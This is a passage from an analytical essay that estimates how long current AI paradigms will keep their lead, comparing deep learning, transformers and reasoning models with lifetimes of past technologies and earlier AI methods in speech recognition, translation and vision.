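$$\lambda(t) = \frac{1}{t}\left(\frac{t}{\tau}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $\tau$ is the time scale and $\beta$ controls how much it counts. With $\beta = 0$ this is Gott's rule, and with $\beta = 1$ the hazard is a constant $1/\tau$. His example is the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. Gott's rule gives it an even chance of another 123 years. A constant hazard with a time scale of 60 years, roughly a human lifetime, gives 13%, and the halfway setting, $\beta = ½$, gives about 30%.

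For AI, ten years can serve as a placeholder, in line with Karen Hao's claim that a different technique has dominated each decade. The chances of an end within five years are then:

| Era | Age only (β = 0) | Halfway (β = ½) | Constant hazard (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 26% | 32% | 39% |
| Transformers | 34% | 37% | 39% |
| Reasoning models | 69% | 53% | 39% |

The time scale raises the estimate for deep learning, which has already outlasted it, and lowers the estimate for reasoning models, which are still young. With a time scale of 20 years, the halfway figures drop to 24%, 28% and 42%. Age still affects the forecast somewhat, but the forecast now depends heavily on the time scale, which has to come from other cases.

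Gott accepts that such data can improve on his rule, and works through an example. When his paper appeared in May 1993, Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days. Age alone gave a 95% range of 3 to 4,953 more days in office. Using the terms of earlier presidents narrowed the range to 72 to 4,295 days. Adding the two-term limit, the chance of re-election and the risks of death or removal narrowed it to 226 to 2,796 days, and Clinton left office 2,795 days later.

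## Lifetimes of past technologies as a reference class

Technologies are harder to use as comparison cases than the terms of earlier presidents, because they do different jobs and have no definite start and end dates. The compact disc lasted 36 years if measured from its first sales to the last year in a researcher's data, but only 21 years if measured from the year it overtook the cassette to the year downloads overtook it. Deep learning's 14.2 years are counted from when it took the lead, so 21 years is the fairer comparison, but the published average for music formats uses lifetimes measured the first way. Before averaging any lifetimes, a forecaster has to check what each researcher timed and how they dated the end.

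### Surges and the spread of technologies

In *From long waves to great surges* (2015), the economist Carlota Perez replaces the older idea of long economic waves with "great surges" of technological development. You On AI Field Guide's *Five Great Surges* dates their starts to Arkwright's cotton mill in 1771, Stephenson's Rocket locomotive in 1829, the age of steel and electricity in 1875, Ford's Model T in 1908 and Intel's microprocessor in 1971. The intervals between these dates are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years, with a mean of 50. The current surge has lasted 55 years so far.

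These intervals run from the start of one surge to the start of the next, and the older technologies don't stop when a new surge begins. Cars kept getting better long after the microprocessor arrived. The dates within a surge are also imprecise. Perez splits each surge into an early phase driven by financial capital and a later phase driven by production, with a turning point in between. Her book on the theory put the current turning point at the dot-com bubble. According to the newsletter Stratechery, she wrote in 2019 that she saw the present as "the 1930s," with the turning point still under way.

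Perez sees AI as a development within the computing and communications revolution, not as a surge of its own. She thinks it might become that revolution's third leap, after the microprocessor and the internet (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2024). A forecaster who gave deep learning 50 years because a surge lasts that long would be applying the lifetime of a whole revolution to one part of it.

Arnulf Grübler's *Time for a Change* measures how quickly technologies spread by their diffusion time, the number of years a technology takes to grow from 10% to 90% of its eventual extent. The US canal network took 31 years, railways 55 and surfaced roads 64. Cars took 12 years to replace horses, and new steelmaking processes took from under 20 years to nearly 70.

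The choice of thresholds changes these numbers a lot. If growth follows a logistic curve with growth rate $b$, the time it takes to go from a share $f$ to a share $1-f$ is

$$\Delta t = \frac{2}{b}\ln\frac{1-f}{f}$$

Going from 5% to 95% therefore takes 34% longer than going from 10% to 90%, and going from 1% to 99% takes about twice as long. Canals took 31 years to go from 10% to 90%, which implies about 42 years from 5% to 95%, and Grübler puts the span from 1% to 99% at about 60 years.

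A diffusion time also leaves out everything after growth stops. Canals reached their greatest length in 1851 and then declined quickly because railways took their traffic, but the 31 years cover only the building of the network. They indicate how long people take to adopt a technology, not how long it stays ahead of its competitors.

### Growth curves in patents

*The hunt for S-shaped growth paths in technological innovation* (Andersen, 1999) covers by far the most cases, and it times something closer to a slowdown in invention. Andersen sorted US patents granted between 1890 and 1990 into 56 fields, such as aircraft, semiconductors and distillation. For each field she kept a running stock of patents in which every patent loses its value evenly over 30 years, so the stock grows only while new patents add more value than old ones lose. A growth period ended when the stock shrank for two years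 in a row. She found 172 growth periods, kept the 140 with at least five years of data, and fitted a logistic curve to each. The fit was good enough to use for 106 of them.

She measured each curve from 5% to 95% of its ceiling:

| Length of growth curve | Number of curves |
|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 34 |
| 10 to 20 years | 27 |
| 20 to 30 years | 25 |
| 30 to 40 years | 10 |
| 40 to 50 years | 4 |
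| 50 years or more | 6 |

The median length is about 17 years and the mean about 20, assuming the curves are spread evenly within each band. Andersen found no typical length and no trend toward shorter or longer curves over the century.

A technology often outlasts its curve. Aircraft patents went through a full curve between 1923 and 1938, but the airspeed record has risen more than fourfold since, mostly because of jets. Motor vehicles have a curve from 1954 to 1991, although cars had finished replacing horses in the 1930s. Instruments and controls went through one curve of 18 years and then another of 63. A curve is therefore best understood as one burst of invention within a field. That makes it a reasonable match for an AI era, which is one approach within a longer-lived field.

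Andersen's rules for choosing curves bias the average length of her growth periods in opposite directions. She dropped any curve that hadn't passed 60% of its estimated ceiling, because below that point an S-curve is hard to tell from exponential growth. This is sensible for testing whether S-curves exist, but it excludes fields that were still growing exponentially in 1990, which are the ones most like deep learning today. She also required five years of data, which removed 32 short growth periods. The published counts don't show which effect is larger.

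Andersen's success in fitting finished curves also doesn't mean that forecasters can fit one to AI and read off when it will end. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) used S-curves to forecast the number of research papers in technical fields. For most fields, the forecasts were about as accurate as those from a standard method that extrapolates a series from its own past values. For a minority of emerging technologies, the errors were roughly a hundred times larger. Andersen's work is useful here for the spread of lengths among her curves.

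### Changes in the leading device

In computing hardware, a field close to AI, new technologies have replaced the leading one four times. The inventor Ray Kurzweil divides the field's history into electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. By rough dates, relays led for about five years from 1940, vacuum tubes for about fourteen and separate transistors for under ten. Integrated circuits have led since then, for more than 55 years.

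Any fair use of this series has to include integrated circuits, which have already led for longer than the other three technologies combined. They are a censored case, meaning that only their minimum lifetime is known because they still lead. Averaging only the three finished cases gives about nine years, which makes deep learning look old.

Fast progress in computing continued after these hardware eras ended. Nordhaus estimates in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* that performance has improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since people did calculations by hand. An earlier version of the study, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), estimates that computing power grew an average of 55% per year from 1940 to 2001, after perhaps a tenfold improvement in the whole century before World War II. An average over six decades could hide a few slow years around each change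 in hardware, so it is weaker evidence about whether returns dipped.

Even when one technology clearly displaces another, the date can be ambiguous. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, tracked the screen resolution of computer monitors. Liquid crystal displays first passed the older cathode ray tubes in 1996, but the tubes regained the lead for a few years before falling behind for good in 2001. Counting from 1929, when cathode ray tubes were new, they lasted 67 years to the first date or 72 to the second. A technology can also stay in use after it loses the lead. Chandrasekaran, Tellis and James (2021), in *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation*, point out that old and new technologies can coexist for a long time, partly because some customers use both.

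Exhaustion is even harder to date. Clayton Christensen, a business scholar who studied the disk drive industry in the early 1990s, found that companies ran out of improvements from the same component at different times. Some drive makers switched from ferrite to thin-film recording heads well before others, which kept raising the performance of ferrite heads past the point where their rivals had switched. The same could happen in AI if one laboratory abandons an approach that another can still improve.

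Successive generations of one product form a narrow reference class. *Multigeneration Innovation Diffusion* covers 45 technologies in 15 industries, with time scales ranging from 2 years for memory chips to more than 30 for steelmaking. The longer the time between two generations, the more slowly customers adopted the later one.

### Music formats and the fragility of small samples

An average lifetime based on a few technologies can be unreliable, as recorded music shows. Coccia (2019), in *Killer technologies*, measured the lifetimes of three music formats from the first to the last year of their US revenues. The 8-track tape lasted 17 years, the cassette 41 and the CD 35, for a mean of 31. Coccia (2020), in *Cyclical phenomena in technological change*, added vinyl, which lasted 89 years, and extended the CD's lifetime by one year. These changes raised the mean to about 46 years and the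 standard deviation from 12 years to 31.

Adding vinyl raised the mean lifetime by almost half. The median rose only from 35 years to 38.5, so it is the better choice when a forecaster has only a few cases. But using the median doesn't correct problems with the dates. Vinyl's 89 years run from a 1930 record to 2019, the last year of data. The CD's end date is also just the last year of data, and both formats still sell. If vinyl's start is moved to 1948, when Columbia introduced its long-playing record, the mean falls from 46 years to 41. Coccia also gives the cassette's last year as 2005 in one table and 2008 in another.

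The choice of end point affects the average lifetime more than any of this. Coccia lists the year in which each format's successor took more than half of the revenue. Counting from launch to that year gives 15 years for the 8-track, 27 for the cassette, 28 or 29 for the CD and 11 for downloads, a mean of about 20. Counting only the years in which a format led gives 21 for the CD (1991 to 2012) and 3 for downloads, which streaming overtook in 2015. Sales figures from one source for one industry can therefore give an average lifetime of 12, 20, 31 or 46 years.

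### Market life and improvement life

A technology's market life is how long people buy or use it, while its improvement life is how long it keeps getting better quickly. Improvement life is the relevant measure for AI, because a forecast of self-accelerating research depends on current returns continuing, and people could keep using transformers for decades after those returns fall.

The CD is an extreme case of the difference. Philips and Sony fixed its sampling rate and resolution before launch, so the sound quality the format allowed never improved, yet its market life was 36 years.

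Sood and colleagues have the best data on how technologies improve. They followed technologies in six markets, including lighting, batteries, printers and computer memory, and recorded the best performance of any product on sale each year. The performance of most technologies stayed flat for a while, then jumped. They estimated the average wait between jumps for 25 technologies. The median was about 4.5 years, and the range was from 1.25 years for magnetic storage to almost 20 for incandescent light bulbs.

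Magnetic storage and incandescent bulbs had both been around for more than 70 years by the end of the study. Magnetic storage was still doubling in density about every 28 months, while incandescent bulbs had improved by only 1% or 2% per year since 1879. So a long market life is compatible with either fast or slow improvement, and neither can be used to estimate the other.

Benson and Magee (2018), in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, describe improvement rates as ranging from about 3% to 65% per year across fields, but as roughly constant over time within each field. If that holds for AI, the field's age alone is little reason to expect a slowdown. This is hard to reconcile with S-curves, in which progress inevitably slows. Part of the explanation may be that a field is broad enough to keep a steady pace by moving from one approach to the next, as computing did.

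The long waits also matter for deciding when an approach has run out. A forecaster might declare exhaustion after two years of returns below half their 2026 level. For past technologies, a rule that short would often have been premature, because the average wait between improvements was longer than two years in 23 of the 25. In an example from Sood and Tellis, gas-discharge lighting stagnated for many years and lost its lead to arc-discharge lamps, then improved substantially after almost 20 years and took the lead back. AI models improve far more often than lamps, so a two-year pause would be stronger evidence of exhaustion for AI, but still not conclusive.

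None of these researchers divided improvement by the effort behind it. Sood and colleagues list the lack of data on research spending as a limitation. Some technologies may therefore have kept improving for a long time despite falling returns, because companies spent more on research each year.

### The lifetimes side by side

| Source and measure | Cases | Lifetime | Kind of ending | Closeness to AI |
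|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez: time between the starts of surges | 4 intervals, 1 surge still running | 33 to 63 years, mean 50 | None, since old technologies continue | Low: AI is one part of a surge |
| Grübler: growth of US transport networks from 10% to 90% | 3 | 31 to 64 years | Adoption levels off | Low: construction and demand set the pace |
| Andersen: growth of patent stocks from 5% to 95% | 106 | Median about 17 years, mean about 20 | Roughly exhaustion | Medium: measures invention, in fields of similar breadth |
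| Computing hardware: years in the lead | 3 finished, 1 running | About 5 to 14 years; over 55 so far for integrated circuits | Displacement | Fairly high: general-purpose computing, but physical devices |
| Sood and colleagues: cathode ray tubes, from introduction to loss of lead | 1 | 67 or 72 years | Displacement | Low: a single physical device |
| *Multigeneration Innovation Diffusion*: successive product generations | 45 | 2 to over 30 years | Replacement by a newer version | Medium for new model versions, low for whole eras |
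| Coccia: music formats, from first to last revenue | 3 or 4 | Mean 31 or 46 years | Market nearly disappears | Low: measures market life |
| Coccia's data: music formats, from launch to loss of lead | 4 | 11 to 29 years, mean about 20 | Displacement | Low to medium: right ending, wrong kind of product |
| Coccia's data: CDs and downloads, years in the lead | 2 | 21 and 3 years | Displacement | Medium: same measure as for the AI eras |
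| Sood and colleagues: waits between improvements | 25 | 1.25 to 20 years, median about 4.5 | None, only a pause | Medium: useful for avoiding false alarms |

The figures range from 1.25 to 72 years, mostly because people timed different things, so an average of them all would be meaningless.

### Four tests of fit

A set of past lifetimes is a good reference class for an AI era to the extent that it passes these tests:

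1. The past cases ended in the same way as the ending in the forecast.
2. They are about as general as the AI era.
3. Researchers chose them without regard to how long they lasted.
4. They faced similar limits, which for AI means the limits of a method of computation and not those of a physical device.

The test on endings removes the most figures. Andersen's curves can be used, with some caution, to forecast exhaustion, but not displacement. The music formats lost their markets to better products, so they can be used only to forecast displacement. No source in the table covers absorption, which leaves no end date to record. This gap is serious for transformers, since developers already mix attention with other components.

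Grübler ranks technological changes by generality, from small improvements to major changes in a single technology, changes in whole systems of technologies, and changes in clusters of systems together with the institutions around them. Broader changes usually take longer to spread. Perez's surges are at the broadest level, and a new generation of memory chip is near the narrowest. Deep learning is probably a system of technologies, because it brought its own chips, software and research methods. The transformer is a major change in a single technology. Reasoning models are harder to place, but they began as a new way of training an existing kind of model, which puts them nearer the narrow end.

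Studies like these are often criticized for including only successes, and Grübler says that a realistic history of innovation would consist mostly of nonstarters. Leaving out failures would ruin a forecast of whether a new invention will catch on, but it matters much less here, because deep learning has already led for 14 years and should be compared with other technologies that took the lead. Leaving out cases that haven't ended is more damaging, because it makes eras look shorter than they are. Coccia's averages leave out streaming and downloads, the average for finished hardware eras leaves out integrated circuits, and Andersen's curves leave out fields that were still growing fast. The music averages also have an error that makes eras look longer, because Coccia treats formats that still sell as finished but dates them by market life.

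No class in the table passes the test on limits. A light bulb's filament melts above a certain temperature, whereas deep learning is a mathematical procedure that developers can move to better chips and train on new kinds of data. It might therefore last longer than a device. But data, electricity and money could still run short, and a method of computation is easier to replace. Cars took 12 years to replace horses, which Grübler attributes to both having working lives of about 10 to 12 years. Catalytic converters also took 12 years to spread, for the same reason. A laboratory with a better kind of model doesn't have to wait for the old one to wear out, and can often run the new one on the same chips. Lifetimes of physical products are therefore likely to overstate how long an AI approach could keep its lead after a better rival appeared, though they are less misleading about how long a rival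 takes to appear.

A technology can improve faster without running out sooner, so faster improvement alone doesn't justify shortening all the older lifetimes, as some forecasters would do. Sood and colleagues found that newer technologies improve in larger jumps with shorter waits between them, but Andersen's curves didn't get shorter. In lecture slides on the same subject, Grübler calls the acceleration of change "more myth than reality" and says that the basic patterns of diffusion haven't changed. The case for shortening the lifetimes is stronger for AI, but it rests on the exponential growth of AI's computing power and not on a general speeding up of technology.

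### Which cases suit which AI era

Andersen's curves are the best of these reference classes for forecasting when deep learning as a whole will be exhausted. They cover many fields of similar breadth and measure the growth of invention instead of sales. Their mean of about 20 years is twice the ten-year placeholder for AI's time scale, so using it lowers the estimated chance of an early end. Deep learning's starting point is uncertain, however, because Andersen counts from when a field reaches 5% of its ceiling, and nobody knows deep learning's ceiling. Deep learning could have passed 5% in 2012, or several years later if its ceiling is very high. If it passed 5% later, it is younger than 14.2 years on her measure.

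Computing hardware is the closest reference class for the displacement of deep learning, but it has few cases, and the forecast depends on which one deep learning resembles. Vacuum tubes lost their lead at about deep learning's current age, while integrated circuits at that age had more than four decades ahead of them. Integrated circuits may be the better match, because engineers kept replacing their designs and manufacturing methods without giving up the basic approach, and deep learning has already survived the change from recurrent networks to transformers. But any approach looks adaptable until it is displaced, so this resemblance deserves only modest weight.

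Transformers are a single design, so the most relevant comparison is with how long other leading designs stayed in front. The best data for this are the years that computing hardware, CDs and downloads spent in the lead. Apart from integrated circuits, these range from 3 to 21 years, with transformers near the middle at 9.5. About ten years is therefore a defensible time scale for the displacement of transformers, although it rests on five finished cases from two industries. Andersen's curves are too broad for this purpose because her fields would group transformers with recurrent networks and image models, and a curve could continue through a complete change of design.

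None of these classes works well for reasoning models. Memory chip generations are about the right breadth, but each one replaces the last on a fairly regular schedule, whereas reasoning models introduced a new source of improvement that later models may keep. The waits between improvements can help a forecaster judge whether a pause is unusual, but they aren't lifetimes. Applying a figure of 20 or 30 years from the table would mean treating a 2.2-year-old training method as if it were an industry. Earlier AI methods are a more natural comparison because they are closer in breadth and are also methods of computation.

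## Lifetimes of earlier AI methods as a reference class

The best-known forecast of deep learning's end based on earlier AI methods appeared in MIT Technology Review in January 2019. *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019) tracked how often particular words appeared each year in the abstracts of all papers in the "artificial intelligence" section of arXiv, an open database of research papers, up to November 2018. Words linked to hand-written rules, such as "logic" and "constraint," declined the most, while words linked to machine learning, such as "data" and "network," grew the most. Neural networks became much more popular from the early 2010s, and reinforcement learning followed a few years later.

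The forecast draws on a longer history, in which Hao names one dominant technique for each decade: neural networks in the late 1950s and 1960s, symbolic approaches in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks (which represent how likely events are to go together) in the 1990s, support vector machines (which sort data by finding the widest boundary between categories) in the 2000s, and neural networks again in the 2010s. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told her that the 2020s should be no different. If the pattern holds, deep learning might soon lose its dominance.

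The word counts give this list little support. They begin in 1993, after three of the six reigns had ended. For the 1990s and 2000s, Hao found steady competition among several methods, which is hard to reconcile with Bayesian networks dominating one decade and support vector machines the next. Only the shift to neural networks is clear in the counts.

Word counts also measure the attention a method gets, not the gains it produces. Researchers may crowd into a method because it keeps producing large gains, or because many others already use it. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* gives economic reasons to expect the second, since wider adoption can make a technology more attractive than its competitors. A falling count is just as ambiguous, because people may stop writing about a method when it stops improving or when it works well enough to take for granted.

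### Scoring the 2019 forecast

Nearly eight years later, deep learning still leads, so "soon" was wrong on any ordinary reading. Domingos's remark about the 2020s could still come true, but under the age-only rule, deep learning now has only an 18% chance of losing its lead by the end of 2029. Sources differ on how strongly the article worded its original claim. The blog beSpacific quoted the subtitle as saying that the era "is coming to an end," while a copy saved in 2022 has "may come to an end."

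One miss is weak evidence against the method. Deep learning was 6.3 years old when the article appeared, so the age-only rule would have implied about a 55% chance of it ending by now. A constant hazard of 10% per year, one way to turn a ten-year rhythm into a probability, gives almost the same figure. Someone who believed that AI methods lead for ten years on average should be only mildly surprised that deep learning has lasted. The miss is stronger evidence against a strict schedule in which a new technique arrives every decade.

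Hao was right about the rise of reinforcement learning, which later became central to reasoning models. But developers used it to train deep networks rather than replace them, so a forecaster who assumed that the fastest-growing technique would probably replace deep learning would have been wrong. In 2026, MIT Technology Review put "LLMs+" on a list of ten things that matter in AI, and TechTarget summarized the idea as more large language models following the current ones.

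### Domingos's second forecast

Seven months after Hao's article, Axios' *A reality check for AI hubris* reported Domingos's prediction that deep learning alone could drive another 20 years of advances, which would take it to about 2039. Frank Chen, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had guessed 40 years. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the data supported continuing success but that nobody could tell how far it would go.

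Domingos's two statements are consistent if they refer to different kinds of ending. Hao was writing about which technique dominates the field, so in her article an era ends when another technique takes over. The Axios prediction was about how long deep learning would keep producing advances, so the era would end when those advances ran out. A rival could take the lead in 2028 while deep learning kept improving until 2039.

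Still, each prediction makes the other less likely. A method that keeps improving for 20 years is harder for a rival to overtake than one that has stalled. Domingos also complained to Axios that the field had become too focused on deep learning and was neglecting other ideas. That neglect makes it less likely that a rival would be ready in the 2020s. Someone who believed everything he told Axios should have given the forecast in Hao's article a fairly low probability. The Axios prediction has held up better so far and is also more relevant to current returns.

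In *Can AI Ever Reach AGI?* (2025), an episode of the Eye on AI podcast, Domingos argued that deep learning won't reach artificial general intelligence unless researchers unify it with four other traditions, including symbolic and Bayesian AI. Such a unification would end the deep learning era by absorption, which neither of his 2019 statements clearly covers.

### How to divide the history of AI

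Hao's list gives lifetimes of ten years partly because it divides history into decades. Chollet's *Deep Learning with Python* treats symbolic AI as one dominant paradigm that lasted over 30 years and included both the symbolic approaches Hao assigns to the 1970s and the knowledge-based systems she assigns to the 1980s. Hao and Chollet also disagree about the 1960s, which she assigns to neural networks and he assigns to symbolic AI.

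| Way of dividing AI history | Finished eras | Mean lifetime | Era now running |
|---|---|---|---|
| One technique per decade (Hao) | 5 | About 10 years | Neural networks, since the early 2010s |
| Families of methods: symbolic AI, earlier machine learning, deep learning | 2 | About 28 years | Deep learning, 14.2 years |
| Symbolic AI, then all data-driven AI (Cristianini) | 1 | Over 30 years | Data-driven AI, about 36 years |

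The choice of time scale has a large effect on the forecast. Caves's halfway formula gives deep learning a 32% chance of ending within five years if the time scale is ten years, and a 21% chance if it is 28 years.

Cristianini takes his criterion for a new era from Kuhn. A paradigm changes when a research community adopts new assumptions and values, and the change shows in the success stories that researchers cite as examples. He looked for such changes in the contents of AI's longest-running conference series. By this criterion, it's doubtful that 2012 began a new era, because deep learning won that year's ImageNet contest under the existing rules. The contest had ranked programs by their accuracy on a shared set of photographs since 2010.

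The past eras also need to match the present one in breadth. Bayesian networks and support vector machines are single techniques, whereas deep learning is a family that includes recurrent networks, transformers and the convolutional networks that won the ImageNet contest. Deep learning is therefore closer in breadth to symbolic AI, and the transformer is closer to one of Hao's techniques. If we count single techniques, the ten-year rhythm may even have continued, because the transformer, itself a neural network, took over soon after neural networks became dominant in the 2010s. Hao's list is therefore better suited to forecasting the end of transformers than the end of deep learning. Broad families are a better match for deep learning, but only two of their eras have finished, and the dates of both are rough.

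### Speech recognition

Single fields offer more cases and firmer dates, because researchers in a field test competing methods on the same data. The hidden Markov model (HMM) was the leading method in speech recognition for decades. It treats speech as a series of hidden states, each corresponding to part of a speech sound, and looks for the words most likely to have produced the recording. Engineers usually combined it with Gaussian mixtures, statistical models that measure how well a short slice of sound fits each state.

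Wegmann and Gillick (2010), in *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?*, wrote that researchers had first applied hidden Markov models (HMMs) to speech over 35 years earlier and that the field had adopted them over 20 years earlier. So HMMs had taken the lead by about 1990. In 2012, deep networks began to replace the Gaussian mixtures used with HMMs, according to *Deep Learning for Distant Speech Recognition* (2017), so the lead lasted about 22 years. The same work says HMMs with Gaussian mixtures were dominant for more than three decades, which would mean they took the lead by the early 1980s.

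Progress in speech recognition had nearly stopped before deep networks arrived. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) lists error rates on Switchboard, a collection of recorded phone calls. The rate fell from 43% in 1995 to 19.3% in 2000 and 15.2% in 2004. In 2010 Wegmann and Gillick still put it at around 15%, even though developers had been training on ever larger amounts of speech. After deep networks arrived, several laboratories reached 12% to 14% with much simpler systems, and IBM reached 8.0% in 2015. The tests differed somewhat from year to year, but not enough to explain six years of almost no improvement between two periods of rapid improvement.

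Wegmann and Gillick also suggested that a false assumption was holding the method back. An HMM assumes that, once the hidden states are known, each slice of sound is independent of the slices around it, and everyone in the field knew this was false. They and their colleagues had concluded from earlier experiments on artificial speech that fit the model's assumptions that recognizers would make very few errors if real speech fit them too. Nobody has identified a comparable flaw that limits how far deep learning can improve.

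The HMM outlasted the Gaussian mixtures. Deep networks at first replaced individual components without changing the overall design, according to *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023). The best systems in 2016 were still hybrids of HMMs and neural networks, according to *Advances in All-Neural Speech Recognition* (2016). By late 2021, "end-to-end" systems, which use a single neural model for the whole task, had the best accuracy on most benchmarks, but a large proportion of commercial products still used hybrids, as Li noted in *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021). End-to-end systems were still the state of the art in 2025, according to *Code-Switching in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025).

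HMMs in any form therefore led for roughly 26 to 31 years, counting from 1990. They provide the example of absorption that the technology classes lacked. The end date of their era moves by up to nine years depending on whether we choose the point when neural networks entered the best systems or the point when the last HMM left them. If developers replace attention in transformers piece by piece, forecasters could face an equally wide range of end dates.

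### Machine translation

Statistical machine translation uses large collections of translated text to learn which words and phrases correspond, then chooses the most probable translation. Its starting date is uncertain. According to *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020), hand-written linguistic rules dominated until the end of the 1980s and the first statistical models appeared in 1990. A survey, *Neural Machine Translation* (2020), states that rules dominated until the 2000s. Another survey, *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Neural Machine Translation* (2020), states that the statistical method was mainstream for 20 years.

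The end date is much clearer. Statistical systems still dominated in 2015. At a leading annual contest in 2016, a neural system from the University of Edinburgh won or tied for first in seven of eight translation directions among entries trained only on the permitted data. That September, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster et al., 2016) reported that Google's neural system made 60% fewer errors on average than the statistical one the company was using. The statistical method had therefore led for between 16 and 26 years. Its most successful design, which translates phrases instead of single words, dates from 2003 and became dominant soon afterward, so it led for about 12 years.

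Statistical machine translation was probably still improving when neural systems overtook it, although progress had slowed for one design, the phrase-based system. *Neural Machine Translation* (Sennrich, 2018) charts Edinburgh's English-to-German results on one test, scored by BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. Edinburgh's phrase-based systems improved only from 20.3 to 21.5 between 2013 and 2016. But an earlier version of the chart, in a 2016 work by Sennrich with the same title, also includes statistical systems that use grammatical structure, and these rose from 19.4 to 22.1. *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2014) found no sign of stagnation in the years just before that. Online workers rated translations on a 100-point scale, and after adjustment for the difficulty of the texts, the estimated average gain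 from 2007 to 2012 was 10 points across seven language pairs.

Neural systems also overtook phrase-based translation with little warning. The best neural score on Sennrich's chart was 18.9 in 2015, below the statistical systems, and 24.7 a year later. Wu and colleagues say neural systems had usually been less accurate than phrase-based ones, especially when both were trained on very large collections of text. A forecaster who waited for the old method to stop improving, or for a rival to match it in the largest systems, would have had almost no time to react.

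### Computer vision

Before deep learning, vision researchers wrote formulas that summarized small patches of an image, mostly by the direction of their edges, and trained a program on the summaries. The best-known of these hand-designed features were SIFT and HOG. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) credits them with much of the previous decade's progress, so they led from about 2003. They lost the lead in labeling whole photographs in 2012 and in locating objects within photographs about a year later, which gives them a lifetime of around ten years.

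Deep learning quickly replaced hand-designed features in computer vision. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody entered a deep learning model in the 2010 or 2011 ImageNet contests, one team did in 2012, and by 2014 nearly every entry was one. *Recent Advances in Object Detection* (2018) describes the large literature on hand-designed features as "wiped out in less than five years."

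Progress in locating objects in images had slowed before deep learning arrived. Girshick and colleagues write that the gains from 2010 to 2012 were small and came from combining existing systems or making minor changes to them. Their program, which used a convolutional network, then raised the top score on the 2010 version of PASCAL VOC, a standard test, from 40.4% to 53.7%.

*Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015) estimated how close the old method, HOG, was to its limit. The researchers asked online workers to spot objects in pictures that showed only the information HOG keeps. The workers only tied with a leading program at recognizing cars. If people couldn't find the object either, HOG had discarded the information needed to find it, so the researchers concluded that the program was probably very close to the limit of what HOG allowed.

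The evidence of slowing is weaker for labeling whole images. The winning ImageNet error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, but two contests are too few to show a trend, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that the organizers changed the categories in between. *Return of the Devil in the Details* (2014) reports that scores for hand-designed features on an older PASCAL VOC test rose from 54.5% in 2008 to 61.7% in 2010. Convolutional networks reached 73.4% on that test in late 2013.

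Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters that learn to respond to particular patterns, then led for at least eight years. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reports that vision transformers began to overtake them in the 2020s as the favored general-purpose design, but it also presents a modernized convolutional network that could compete with the transformers. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) reports that convolutional networks trained on about four billion labeled images matched the published results of vision transformers that had used similar amounts of computing power. Researchers' preferences had changed, but there is much less evidence that convolutional networks had become the worse design.

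It's hard to tell whether progress in convolutional networks had slowed by then. So few errors were left on ImageNet, the main benchmark, that a smaller yearly improvement would be weak evidence of a slowdown. The winning error rate fell from 16.4% in 2012 (for entries using only the contest's own training data) to 3.57% in 2015, below the 5% or so of a trained person, and to 2.25% in 2017. The organizers then retired the contest, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

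### The subfield lifetimes side by side

| Method | Took the lead | Lost the lead | Lifetime | Had progress slowed first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMs with Gaussian mixtures, in speech | By about 1990 | 2012 | About 22 years, or over 30 on an earlier start | Yes, error rates were flat for about six years |
| HMMs of any kind, in speech | By about 1990 | Between 2016 and 2021 | About 26 to 31 years | No, not after neural networks joined them |
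| Statistical translation | 1990 to 2000 | 2016 | 16 to 26 years | Probably not overall |
| Phrase-based statistical translation | Soon after 2003 | 2016 | About 12 years | Yes, on one test |
| Hand-designed features, in vision | About 2003 | 2012 or 2013 | About 10 years | Yes for locating objects, unclear for labeling images |
| Convolutional networks, in vision | 2012 | 2020s, disputed | At least 8 years | Unknown, because the benchmark wore out |

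The rows overlap, so averaging all six would count some methods twice. Phrase-based translation was one kind of statistical translation, and the two speech rows describe the same HMMs with different end dates. Eras defined by a single design were shorter on the whole than those defined by a broad approach. Among the single designs, phrase-based translation lasted about 12 years and convolutional networks at least 8. Among the broad approaches, hand-designed features lasted about 10 years, HMMs with Gaussian mixtures about 22 and statistical translation 16 to 26.

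### How much weight the class can bear

These cases are the most similar to the AI eras. They are all methods of computation, so they pass the test that no class of physical technologies passed. They also ended in ways that matter for the forecast, and researchers measured their performance for years beforehand. Their main weakness is that they aren't independent.

The broad approaches took the lead at different times, perhaps more than a decade apart, but deep learning overtook them all between 2012 and 2016. *Adaptation Algorithms for Neural Network-Based Speech Recognition* (2020) explains why this happened in speech. Early neural systems couldn't match HMMs because computers were too slow to train large enough networks, and they overtook HMMs once computing power had grown. If roughly the same thing happened in the other fields, HMMs lasted longer than hand-designed features mostly because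 they took the lead earlier. The end dates would then all reflect when deep learning became practical, and a method's age would have had little to do with its replacement.

This is a serious problem for estimating a natural lifespan from the table. The three cases provide less evidence than three independent cases would, and perhaps not much more than one. The evidence does suggest watching for an existing idea that performs poorly today only because computers are too slow for it. Such an idea might look unpromising until shortly before it took over, as neural translation did.

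The selection of fields is also biased toward short lifetimes, because deep learning became the leading method in all of them. A field where an older method still led would add a longer, censored lifetime.

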